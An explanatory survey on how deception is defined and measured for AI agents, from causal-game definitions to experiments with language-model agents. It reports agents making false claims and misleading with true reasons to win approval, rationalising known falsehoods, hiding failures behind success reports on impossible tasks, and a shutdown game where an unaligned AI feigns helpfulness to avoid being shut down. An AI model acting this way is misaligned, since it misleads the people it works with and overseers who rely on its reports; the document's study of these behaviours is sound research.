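To predict *b*'s response better, *a* would need a better theory of mind. In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, *a* always simulates a *b* who believes what *a* says, and only afterwards lowers the chance of success to account for *b*'s distrust. If *a* simulated the distrustful *b* correctly, *a* would see that admitting the defect was the way to sell the machine. Sarkadi and colleagues say this kind of deliberate honesty would take a higher order of theory of mind, in which *a* also reasons about what *b* thinks of *a*. If *b* believes the opposite of whatever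 *a* says, *a* might only need to know that rule. But *b* could then start to wonder why *a* was being so frank. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, from the same line of research, studies this sort of competition in simulated societies whose members have different levels of theory of mind.

In the sale, *b*'s earlier beliefs can also lead *a* to think wrongly that the lie worked. *a* thinks that *b* is undecided. In *a*'s picture of *b*, arrows lead from w₂ to both worlds, *a*'s statement removes one of them, and *b* comes to believe that the machine is sound. But *b* read a mechanic's report on the way over, so *b*'s real arrows all lead to worlds where the machine is defective, and *b* rejects statements that conflict with an existing belief. After the lie, B_a B_b φ and B_b ¬φ are both true. If *b* nods politely and doesn't mention the report, *a* continues to believe falsely that *b* was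 deceived.

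## How is deception defined for agents that learn?

Most of the definitions so far refer to what the deceiver believes, and several to what it intends. These terms are easy to apply to Sarkadi and colleagues' car dealer, because its programmers wrote its beliefs and goals into it as separate items. An agent that learns has no beliefs or goals written into it this way. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a program to sell machines, rewarding it for every sale. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program sells well. If the program then tells *b* that a defective machine is sound, none of those numbers is labelled as the program's belief that the machine is defective, B_a ¬φ.

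*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) adds that logics of belief and intention usually take intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt et al., 2021) points out that if we asked a program what it was trying to do, we wouldn't know whether to trust the answer. Of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition of deception, according to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026).

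Researchers who define deception for agents that learn either infer beliefs and intentions from behaviour, leave the deceiver's beliefs and intentions out of the definition, or score the deceiver by what happens to the target.

### A game with causes in it

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, infer them from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables influence which, and probabilities specify how. Some variables describe the world, and others are the agents' decisions or their payoffs, called utilities. In the sale, the machine's condition belongs to the world, *a*'s statement and *b*'s purchase are decisions, and each side's profit is a utility. *a* observes the machine, while *b* observes only the statement. An agent's policy is its rule for what to do given what it observes, whether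 a programmer wrote the rule or training produced it.

The paper's main example is a war game between two agents, *a* and *b*. *a* is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only *a* knows which. *a* defends or retreats, and *b* sees this before deciding whether to attack. *b* gains 1 for attacking a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. *a* gains 2 if *b* doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

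Suppose *b* attacks if and only if *a* retreats. A weak *a* then gets 1 for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. A strong *a* also defends, and gets 3. Since *a* always defends, *b* learns nothing about *a*'s strength from seeing it defend. *b* still thinks *a* is strong with probability 0.9, so it does best not to attack. Neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, which makes this pair of policies a Nash equilibrium.

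### Belief as a way of acting

In this game φ is "*a* is strong". To decide whether *b* believes φ, Ward and colleagues use what philosophers call acceptance, which means acting as though one were certain that a proposition is true. Under their definition, an agent believes φ if it acts as it would if it knew φ to be true, and would have acted differently if it had known φ to be false.

To apply this, we change the game so that *b* can observe whether φ is true. In the changed game, *b* attacks *a* if *a* is weak but not if *a* is strong. In the original game, *b* never attacks. This is how it would act if it knew that *a* was strong, but it would attack if it knew that *a* was weak. So *b* believes φ, and this belief is false whenever *a* is weak.

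By the same test, *a* believes neither φ nor ¬φ, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, even though it can observe its own strength. Its bluff in the war game still counts as deception, because Ward and colleagues' definition only requires that *a* does not believe φ (¬B_a φ). If the definition required *a* to believe φ false (B_a ¬φ), it would exclude the bluff, and also a lie by a seller who calls every machine sound whatever its condition.

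The weaker condition fails to exclude some honest mistakes. Suppose a seller who says "it's sound" about every machine sincerely thinks so this time, but is wrong. By the acceptance test, this seller doesn't believe φ either, and so meets the disbelief condition.

### Would the truth have done as well?

The test of intention also depends on what the agent would have done otherwise. If the truth would have served *a* just as well had *b* been certain to buy anyway, then *a* lied in order to make *b* buy. The seller who paints the machine green because they like green would have painted it even if *b*'s good opinion were certain, so that seller didn't intend the opinion. The lying seller also didn't intend to convince *c*, the eavesdropper.

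Ward and colleagues (2024) define intention by comparing the expected utilities of the agent's actual policy and an alternative. The agent intended an effect if the alternative would do at least as well as the actual policy when the effect is held fixed at what the actual policy produces, and if fixing anything less would not be enough. The second condition excludes side effects.

In the war game, always defending gives *a* an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest policy, which is to retreat when weak, gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because *b* attacks when *a* retreats. But if *b* were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would give 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3, which is more than 2.9. So *a* bluffs in order to stop *b* attacking. *a* needs this guarantee only when it is weak, so it intends *b*'s restraint only then.

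An agent can intend several outcomes at once. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would have been enough. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Keeping her money would be just as good for her only if we guaranteed all three benefits even if she didn't give. We wouldn't have to guarantee her a place on the mailing list, so she intended only the three benefits.

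These calculations require the agent's utilities and its model of the world, which are usually unknown for a trained system. The 2024 paper therefore gives a second version of the test that uses only behaviour. If the agent changes its policy once we make the effect certain, it intended the effect. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same result for an agent that always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

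They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin at the end. Other researchers had trained an agent on the game and then put the coin right in front of it, but the agent still ran to the end of the level. So getting the coin was not, on its own, the agent's reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin was moved, so it had intended to get the coin.

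They also tried the language model GPT-4, with less clear results. When they told it to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned bananas first, but not if the user mentioned apples, which fits an intention to elicit "banana". GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, but the extra sentence may also have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 put more weight on avoiding harm. The test needs a change that guarantees the effect and alters nothing else, which is hard to do by adding words to a conversation.

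### The full definition

Ward and colleagues start from Carson's account of deception and translate it into these terms. *a* deceives *b* about φ if

1. *a* intends to bring about *b*'s decision,
2. *b* believes φ, and φ is false,
3. *a* does not believe φ.

When *a* is weak in the war game, all three conditions hold: *a* intends for *b* not to attack, *b* falsely believes that *a* is strong, and *a* doesn't believe that it is strong. So *a* deceives *b* in one game out of ten on average.

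Condition 3 excludes a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time but this time sincerely calls it in when it was out. Condition 1 excludes a submarine that honestly tells another submarine where a minefield is but is misheard because of noise. Ward and colleagues explain that the sender didn't intend the false belief, although condition 1 mentions only *b*'s decision. The condition correctly excludes this case if it refers to the decision that *b* actually makes, because the sender didn't want the other submarine to go the wrong way.

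Unlike the formulas from the study of fraud, this definition requires φ to be false (¬φ), so a seller who lies about a machine that turns out to be sound has not deceived *b* about it. It also counts keeping a false belief in place as deception. *b* gives φ a probability of 0.9 both before and after *a* defends, so *a* hasn't changed *b*'s mind, but *b* would have attacked if *a* had retreated.

The definition from Ward and colleagues lacks the evidence condition. They gloss condition 2 as meaning that *b* "is in fact caused" to have a false belief, but the condition itself doesn't mention a cause. Suppose *b* ignores *a* and believes the friend. If *a* knows that *b* isn't listening, *a* can't have lied in order to make *b* buy, so condition 1 fails. But suppose *a* wrongly thinks that *b* is listening, and we judge *a*'s intention by *a*'s own picture of the game, as the 2024 paper does.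 Then *a* intends the purchase, *b* has the false belief, and *a* doesn't believe φ. The three conditions wrongly count this as deception, as O'Neill's definition does.

### Taking success out

Deleting condition 2, the success condition, doesn't define attempted deception, because the remaining conditions are too weak. A seller who admits that the machine is defective and hopes *b* will buy it for parts isn't trying to deceive *b*, but still intends to bring about *b*'s decision and doesn't believe φ. Without condition 2, nothing in the definition connects *a*'s aim with φ.

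We can make the connection part of the intention instead. Then *a* attempts to deceive *b* about φ if *a* doesn't believe φ and, in some case where φ is false, *a* intends *b* to act as *b* would if *b* knew φ was true, and not as *b* would if *b* knew φ was false. The honest seller of parts doesn't meet this condition, because the seller wants *b* to make a purchase that *b* would make even knowing about the defect.

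Suppose in the war game *b* has a scout who reports *a*'s true strength, and *a* doesn't know about the scout. When *a* is weak, it defends, expecting a utility of 2, but *b* attacks and *a* gets 0. Since *b* has no false belief, *a* hasn't deceived it. But *a* has tried to, because in the game *a* thinks it is playing, defending prevents the attack. In his work on definitions of intent for algorithms, Hal Ashton requires that intention not depend on success. Ward and colleagues say their test meets this requirement because it uses the agent's own model.

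The test also handles the seller who phones a hundred people without expecting any particular one of them to believe the lie. Under Ashton's requirements, an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely. In some of the cases the seller considers possible, the person on the phone is trusting, and the seller intends the sale in those cases. If the seller were certain that nobody would buy, whatever they were told, the seller would not intend a sale, because no statement could change the outcome. This agrees with the earlier condition that *a* must not rule out success.

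### Leaving the deceiver's mind out

Ward and colleagues call their 2023 definition functional because it infers belief and intention from behaviour. Other functional definitions don't require the deceiver to have an intention. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the target's response must benefit the sender of the signal, which is supposed to separate deception from error. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a similar notion, taken from the study of animals, because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It counts a misrepresentation as deception if it *can* bring about some behaviour in the recipient. A lie to a buyer who isn't convinced may therefore qualify, so this definition is closer to attempted deception even though it doesn't mention trying.

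*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of its examples is CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there. Park and colleagues look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and makes sense as a way of getting something else, such as winning, so they don't need to decide whether CICERO literally had beliefs or goals.

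This removes the deceiver's beliefs from the definition but keeps the target's. That is convenient when the target is human, but if *b* is also a trained program, we need some way to tell what *b* believes. The word "systematic" also makes the definition apply to an agent's habits, so a single successful lie may not count as deception. A habit that "tends towards" false beliefs can count even if many of the lies fail.

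An earlier paper by the authors of the 2023 definition, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, avoids attributing beliefs to either side. It defines an incentive to deceive by three conditions at a Nash equilibrium:

- *a*'s policy makes a difference to *b*'s decision.
- It would make no difference if *b* could observe the fact in question.
- *b* acts differently from how *b* would act after observing that fact.

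The second condition rules out some of the cases that an evidence condition would. For example, if *a* bribed *b* to buy, the bribe would still influence a buyer who could see the defect, so it would not be deception.

Their example is a shutdown game between an AI system, *a*, and a human, *b*. The system is equally likely to share human preferences ("aligned") or not, and only the system knows which. It gets 10 if *b* leaves it running and −10 if *b* shuts it down. An aligned system also gets 1 for helping humans and −1 for not helping, and an unaligned system gets the reverse. *b* gets 1 for leaving an aligned system running or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise. *b* shuts down any system that doesn't help. An unaligned system therefore gets 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and −10 + 1 = −9 by not helping, so it helps. Because both types help, *b* can't tell them apart, leaves both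 running and averages 0. *b* would always get 1 if *b* knew the system's type.

The same definition covers much less familiar cases. In one, an AI system guards a diamond and is rewarded for accurately predicting the diamond's location. It reports coordinates so precise that the human can't understand them and has to guess whether the diamond is still in the vault. The definition counts this as an incentive to deceive. But the system gains nothing from the human's guess and would give the same coordinates if the guess were certain to be right, so by the later test it has no intention to mislead. The human also has no false belief to begin with, only a fifty-fifty guess, which Mahon would call ignorance.

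In another case, an AI system in a nuclear command chain has the goal of preventing a launch and can withhold an intelligence report from the human who decides whether to launch. If an incoming attack is unlikely, the human won't launch without the report, so the system withholds it. By the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the human about the report's contents, even though it hasn't read the report.

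Ward and colleagues describe this generality as both a strength and a weakness. A proof that a system has no incentive to deceive in such a broad sense would be a strong guarantee. But the definition does not distinguish a system that hides its aims from one that is merely hard to understand. They suggested adding intention to the definition to separate the two, and added it in 2023.

### What each side can object to

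Profitable mistakes offer an argument for including intention in the definition. Suppose *a* sincerely but wrongly tells *b* that a machine is sound, *b* buys it, and *a* makes money. *b* has a false belief and has benefited *a* by acting on it, so a definition that requires only these effects counts *a* as a deceiver. Park and colleagues can reply that one mistake isn't a pattern, but that reply is weaker if *a* is an incompetent dealer who makes the same profitable mistake every week.

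The causal test of intention works poorly for habits. Suppose training rewarded a sales program for every sale, and the program learned to say that every machine is sound because buyers believed it. It still says this when we tell it that *b* has already paid, just as the CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level. By the behavioural test it doesn't intend the sale, so by the 2023 definition it isn't deceiving anyone. Yet it makes the false claim because the claim fooled buyers during training, much as a firefly has its signal because the signal fooled other animals. A functional definition therefore counts the program as a deceiver. That seems right if the purpose is to find systems that will mislead people, since a program too inflexible to have intentions can still mislead them.

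These objections belong to the older dispute over unintended deception, but for learned agents the dispute is about more than wording. Park and colleagues argue that debates about definitions give little comfort if AI systems spread false beliefs anyway. That is a good reason to measure the false beliefs, but the cause still matters, because a developer who wants to stop the program misleading buyers needs to know whether it will find another way to make the sale once it can no longer lie about the machine. A program that intends to sell probably would, while one that just repeats a fixed phrase would not.

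Sometimes designers reward deception directly. In the deceptive Markov decision process described in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the agent's reward at each step depends on where it is, what it does, where it ends up, and what an observer currently believes about its goal. Because the reward depends partly on the observer's belief, the agent learns to influence that belief. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same short title as Park and colleagues' paper, describes one strategy for such agents, which is to choose actions that fit several goals equally well. The agent can still fail if it meets an observer who interprets its movements differently from the one in training.

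### Scoring the speaker by the listener's losses

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure how deceptive a speaker is by how much worse off the listener is for having heard it. Their example is also a sale. Sam is selling a house and tells Luca about some of its features, and Luca decides whether to go and see it. Luca starts with certain beliefs, updates them using his own assumptions about how Sam talks, and then does whatever seems best. The measure is called regret:

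regret = listener's expected reward without the conversation − listener's expected reward with it

(The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its text treats positive regret as deception.) The speaker was deceptive if regret is positive, and what the paper calls altruistic if it is negative. Task regret uses what the listener gains from acting as the reward, while belief regret uses the accuracy of the listener's beliefs.

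*a*'s remarks can produce regret without any of them being false, if they are misleading. And a false statement doesn't always produce regret. Suppose *b* thinks the machine has broken down ten times, when it has broken down twice, and *a* says "once". This is false, but it brings *b* closer to the truth, so belief regret is negative.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measure with human judgements. They asked 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was, from 1 to 5, in ten conversations for each of three situations, which gave 1,500 ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a measure rose and fell exactly in line with the ratings, and 0 would mean that it had no linear relationship with them.

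| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In all three situations, people's ratings followed the listener's beliefs more closely than the listener's gains. The combined measure did best, which is unsurprising because the researchers used regression to fit its weights to the same ratings. For nutrition advice, every measure correlated weakly with the ratings, so regret leaves out much of what people were responding to there.

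The measure depends on how a statement affects the listener and ignores what the speaker was trying to do. In the earlier example, the buyer *b* believes the opposite of whatever *a* says. If *a* lies that the machine is sound, *b* concludes that it is defective, and *b*'s beliefs become more accurate. Regret is then negative, so *a* counts as "altruistic". If *a* honestly admits the defect, *b* concludes that the machine is sound, and *a* counts as deceptive.

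Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a simple model of a "naïve" listener, who doesn't expect deception, may be useful even when it is wrong about the real listener. Calculating regret for a listener who trusts *a* brings the score closer to measuring attempts, because it no longer depends on whether *b* is suspicious. *a*'s lie then gets the same positive score with every buyer. The score still doesn't measure intention, because a seller who made an honest mistake would get it too.

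### A buyer who is 60% sure

The choice between measuring beliefs and measuring actions is easiest to see with degrees of belief. Let *b*'s credence in φ, written *p*, be the probability that *b* gives to the machine's being sound. Buying gains *b* 10 if the machine is sound and loses 20 if it is defective, and not buying gains nothing. So *b* expects to gain

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

by buying. This reaches zero at *p* = 2/3, and we assume that *b* buys from that point on. The machine is defective, and *b* starts at *p* = 0.6, where the expected gain is −2. Left alone, *b* wouldn't buy.

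Suppose *a* can send either a weak message, such as "it runs well enough", or a strong one, such as a forged inspection report. The effect of each on *b*'s belief depends on how much more likely *b* thinks the message is if the machine is sound than if it isn't. If *b* thinks the weak message is about 1.24 times as likely and the strong one six times as likely, the weak message raises *p* to 0.65 and the strong one raises it to 0.9.

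| | Weak message | Strong message |
|---|---|---|
| *b*'s credence in φ afterwards | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Increase in distance from the truth | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Gain *b* expects from buying | −0.5 | 7 |
| What *b* does | doesn't buy | buys |
| What *b* actually loses | 0 | 20 |

The second row shows belief misalignment, as Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) define it in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, for one statement about one fact. They prefer it to a version of regret that measures only how far the listener's beliefs moved, because that version gives a move towards the truth the same score as an equal move away from it.

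The strong message is deceptive by both measures. The weak message is slightly deceptive by belief misalignment, since *b* is now more confident of something false, but it isn't deceptive by task regret, because *b* does what it would have done anyway and loses nothing.

Under the acceptance test, *b* believes φ after the strong message, because *b* acts as though the machine were known to be sound. After the weak message, *b* declines to buy. Since *b* would also decline if it knew the machine was defective, but would buy if it knew the machine was sound, the two-part definition implies that *b* believes the machine is defective, even though *b* gives a probability of 0.65 to its being sound. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure. This example suggests that the test can also get the direction of a cautious person's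 opinion wrong.

The result also depends on the stakes. If buying a defective machine cost *b* only 5, *b* would buy at any credence of 1/3 or more. Then *b* would have been ready to buy before *a* said anything, and would already have believed φ by the acceptance test. Neither message would change what *b* does, so task regret would be zero even for the forged report.

Possible-worlds logic doesn't settle the question either. Even at 0.9, *b* considers a defective machine possible, so neither message produces B_b φ. If we rank the two worlds by probability in a plausibility model, the sound world already ranks first at 0.6, so *b* believed φ from the start.

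The weak message matters even though *b* didn't buy, because it can change how *b* responds to a later offer. If *a* now takes 1 off the price, *b*'s expected gain from buying becomes 30*p* − 19, which is −1 at a credence of 0.6 and 0.5 at a credence of 0.65. *b* would have refused the discount without the weak message, but accepts it after receiving the message and ends up 19 worse off. The message had a task regret of zero when scored on its own at the time *a* sent it, and the discount was honest.

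## How do experiments with language-model agents measure attempts and successes?

To apply any of these definitions to a conversation, we need to know what *a* believed and wanted, what *a* said or did, and what *b* believed as a result. Experiments with language-model agents provide only some of this information. A language-model agent is a program that connects a language model, like those behind chatbots, to tools for reading files, sending messages or submitting decisions. Researchers can save a transcript of everything the agent reads, writes and does, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before acting. They must then decide what in the transcript counts as an attempt to deceive and what counts as success.

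### Winning approval

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had *a* submit a proposal and *b* check it against a written policy. The proposals were a plan for using personal data, code with a security flaw, and a draft research report, and each gave *b* grounds to reject it. In some runs the researchers told *a* to win approval by deception. In others they told it to use persuasion or threats, or gave it no such instruction. Six models played *a* and three played *b*. Each side could send at most four messages.

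The researchers counted a statement by *a* about the world or its own powers as a false claim if it contradicted the scenario's documents. After each run, they also asked *a* whether it had said anything it believed false. For a stricter estimate, they counted a run as attempted deception only if *a* had made a false claim and admitted it. Success meant that *b* approved the proposal.

Of the transcripts in which *a* had instructions to deceive, 77% contained a false assertion about the world, ranging from 29% to 99% across models. The total is 79% if we include false claims about *a*'s own powers. *b* approved 44% of proposals when *a* made a false claim and later admitted it, 40% when *a* made one and didn't admit it, and 27% when *a* made none.

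| Model playing *a* | Transcripts with a false claim | Share of these that *a* admits | Approved with a false claim | Approved without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 73% | 52% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39% | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99% | 100% | 49% | too few |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 90% | 55% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99% | 97% | 29% | too few |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94% | 78% | 46% | 39% |
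| All | 79% | 82% | 43% | 27% |

*b* approved 43% of the transcripts with a false claim and 27% of those without one, but this 16-point gap doesn't show that false claims raise the chance of approval. As Smith, Guo and colleagues point out, nobody assigned the false claims at random, so the two groups of transcripts may differ in other ways. The table shows one difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to deceive in 69% of its runs, so it produced nearly half of the transcripts without a false claim, and *b* approved only 5% of those. If we leave this model out and recombine the rounded figures for the other five, approval is roughly 45% with or without a false claim.

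False claims may still help *a* win approval. For each of the four models with enough transcripts both with and without a false claim, approval was 6 to 13 points higher with one. Even these smaller gaps may not be caused by the false claims, because a run ended as soon as *b* approved, so an *a* that won approval with its opening message had no chance to make a false claim later.

The researchers controlled who received the instruction to deceive. The instruction raised approval by about 31 points compared with runs without it, but part of that increase comes from persistence. Runs without the instruction ended at *b*'s first decision, while an *a* with the instruction could keep trying after a rejection. At *b*'s first reply, the difference was only 5 points. The estimate also measures the effect of the instruction, not of false claims themselves. When the researchers told *a* to persuade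 *b* and forbade it to make anything up, 57% of the transcripts still contained a false claim.

### Why approval is not belief

*b* can approve a proposal without believing what *a* said. In 62% of the approvals in the deception runs, *b* had changed its view of how serious some problem was. It may have done so because it believed a false claim or because it gave in to an argument unrelated to the claim. *b* can also believe the claim and still reject the proposal for another reason, like the buyer who believed that the machine was sound but had no money.

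A message in which *b* repeats *a*'s claim as a fact is better evidence of B_b φ than an approval alone. In one approval, *b* wrote that a procedure for handling objections was now documented, although no document contained it and *b*'s only evidence was *a*'s claim. But the success rate counts an approval the same whether or not *b* repeats the claim.

The measure of attempts also misses some statements that *a* had no basis for making. In the code reviews, *b* approved 48% of the time with a false claim and 44% without one, so false claims seem to have made little difference. Smith, Guo and colleagues read a random sample of 30 approvals without a false claim. In 24 of them, *b* had relied at least partly on something *a* said about how the company used the software. No document confirmed or contradicted these statements, and *a* had no way of knowing whether they were true. Like the claim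 of a seller who has never looked at the machine, they may well satisfy the weaker condition ¬B_a φ, but they don't count as false claims because the researchers could not show that they were false.

The researchers also had two agents negotiate a meeting time. When instructed to deceive, *a* got the slot it wanted in about 70% of runs, compared with about 3% without those instructions. The effect is large, but it again measures *b*'s agreement rather than its beliefs.

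### Misleading with true reasons

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the aim to deceive. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) told no agent to deceive, but built a situation in which deception was one way out of a conflict. Four employees of a simulated company leave their agents to decide who works on which task. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in confidential messages that they refuse to work with Bob because of past harassment, but one of them has to. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions not to reveal anything private, while another agent keeps asking for the reasons behind their choices. An agent that wants to keep its employee away from Bob can disclose the real reason, decline to give one or offer a misleading one.

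Taraz and colleagues distinguish false claims from misdirection. A false claim contradicts something the agent had already read, and the agent uses it to get the task it wants or to deflect a question. Misdirection uses only true statements, but presents a substitute reason as the real one. In the sale, *a* might say "I'm moving to a smaller workshop", which is true, when the reason for selling is the crack in the casing. This is a palter that misrepresents *a*'s motive, and *b* may then draw a false conclusion about the machine.

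The main results come from seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model had ten runs, with one agent as Alice and one as Carol, for a total of 140 agents, of which 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those 135, 41 made false claims, 66 misdirected without making a false claim, and 28 did neither. Counting only false statements would therefore have missed more than half of the agents that misled the others. Most of the false claims started from something true, such as a real past project, and drew a conclusion that the agent's other information contradicted. Only 8 of the 41 agents invented something outright.

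A language model assigned these labels in two steps, and human reviewers checked the cases it flagged. The model first read what the agent had seen and posted, then read the agent's written reasoning to see whether the agent had recognised that its claim was false or that its stated reason was not the real one. A false claim kept its label even without this recognition, but misdirection counted only if the reasoning showed it. This requirement makes sense because a true reason isn't misleading if it is the agent's real reason. The misdirection figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose full reasoning is hidden, are therefore not comparable with the others.

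Taraz and colleagues did not measure whether anyone believed the misleading reasons. They recorded whether both tasks ended up with the right staff, which happened in 16 of 70 runs, but this is not a success rate for deception. In most of the other runs, Alice's and Carol's agents both held out. Carol's agent could believe Alice's agent and still refuse to work with Bob. It could also suspect the truth, since it was hiding the same thing. Some agents' reasoning includes doubts about the others' stated motives, so the transcripts contain some evidence about the targets' beliefs that the labels leave out.

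### The appointment at four o'clock

A variation on the experiment gives better evidence of what the agent is trying to do. A colleague, George, asks whether Alice is free at 4 pm, and shortly afterwards Bob proposes 4 pm for the first meeting on his task. If Alice's agent accepts George's request, it can truthfully tell Bob that Alice is busy, although the appointment with George could easily be moved. GPT-5.6 Sol used the appointment as a fixed obstacle to Bob's proposal in 8 of 10 runs, while Kimi K3 rarely did.

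In another version of the experiment, Alice had no objection to Bob, and her agent usually asked George to move the appointment and took the task. The agent treated the same appointment as an obstacle only when it had a reason to want one. This comparison resembles the behavioural test of intention for agents that learn, but it removes the motive instead of guaranteeing the effect.

The two experiments also rank the models differently. In the main experiment, 11 of the 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, whereas every Kimi K3 agent made a false claim or misdirected. Part of the difference may come from the stricter confidentiality instruction in the experiment with George. Still, a single rate of attempted deception for each model would be hard to defend when one model readily makes up a reason and another mainly uses a reason that is already available.

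### Agents that talk themselves round

Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of those 20 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent, for instance, reasoned that calling her strong for the task would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that the claim was "not a lie".

This is a problem for the disbelief condition. Suppose *a* notices the crack in the machine, reasons that "sound" only means that the machine runs, and then tells *b* that it is sound. *a* believed ¬φ (B_a ¬φ) when it noticed the crack, but may no longer believe it when it speaks. At most 8 of the 41 agents meet the condition if we require disbelief at the moment of speaking and go by the written reasoning, but 20 do if we require only that the agent acknowledged the falsehood at some point beforehand.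 Taraz and colleagues use the second rule for acknowledgement, so a later rationalisation doesn't cancel it. They count all 41 as making false claims, because each had read the fact that contradicted its claim.

Part of the problem may be that φ has changed its meaning. *b* will take "sound" to mean more than "it runs", and *a* may still disbelieve that stronger claim, having persuaded itself only of a weaker one. In that case, B_a ¬φ remains true if φ stands for the claim *b* will believe. This doesn't resolve every case, since an agent can also come to believe the original claim. But it is a reason to define the disbelief condition by what the listener will take the words to mean, not by whatever sense lets the speaker accept them.

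An instruction can also change how often agents acknowledge a falsehood without much changing how often they state one. When Taraz and colleagues told agents never to lie on their employee's behalf, about 3 in 10 still made false claims, about as many as before. But the number that did so without acknowledging the falsehood rose from 9 to 16 out of 100. Counting only acknowledged falsehoods would have made this look like an improvement.

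### Votes and victories

Experiments can also measure success by votes. In the game Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill the other players, the crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote on whether to eject a player. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

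Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games in which the model Llama 3.2 played every role. They used another model, Gemini, to classify deceptive utterances as falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) or equivocation (being vague in a way that misleads). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, with the rest unclassified. On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time, and two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

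This measure seems to overcount attempts. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who have no killings to hide. In meetings, 98% of what the agents said was directives, such as proposals to check a particular room, which don't assert much that could be false. The label doesn't distinguish an impostor's vague proposal, which may be an attempt to mislead, from the same words said by a crewmate, who is probably just being vague. Telling them apart requires separate evidence of the speaker's aim.

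None of the three types of deception predicted who won, but Milkowski and Weninger found more equivocation in games with more ejections (a correlation of about 0.56). They suggest that impostors become more evasive as suspicion grows. Another possible explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

Wins are a less direct measure of false belief than votes. An impostor can win by killing quickly, without anyone having a false belief about who did it, and the impostors' chances depended heavily on how many of them there were. An impostor can also convince every crewmate of its innocence and still lose because the crewmates finish their tasks. A crewmate who votes against an innocent player has probably formed the wrong suspicion, but that suspicion may have come from another crewmate's honest mistake, just as *b* may get a false belief from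 a friend. So the finding that deception didn't help the impostors win doesn't show that it misled no one.

### Reports that look better than the work

In the last two settings the target was another agent, but Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report to the user who gave them a task. They set 200 tasks for 11 models and made each task impossible to complete as requested, for example by disabling the tool for reading files. They counted an agent as deceptive if its final report made the task look successful when the record of the run showed it had failed.

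| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average over 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Gave an answer without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Gave an answer without reporting the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The right file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without reporting it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
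| There was no download tool | Didn't report that the download had failed | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | Didn't report that the download had failed | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the two kinds of download task, agents also saved a made-up version of the missing file in 22% and 45% of cases. GPT-5 often did this too, but it consistently labelled the file as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted this as honest.

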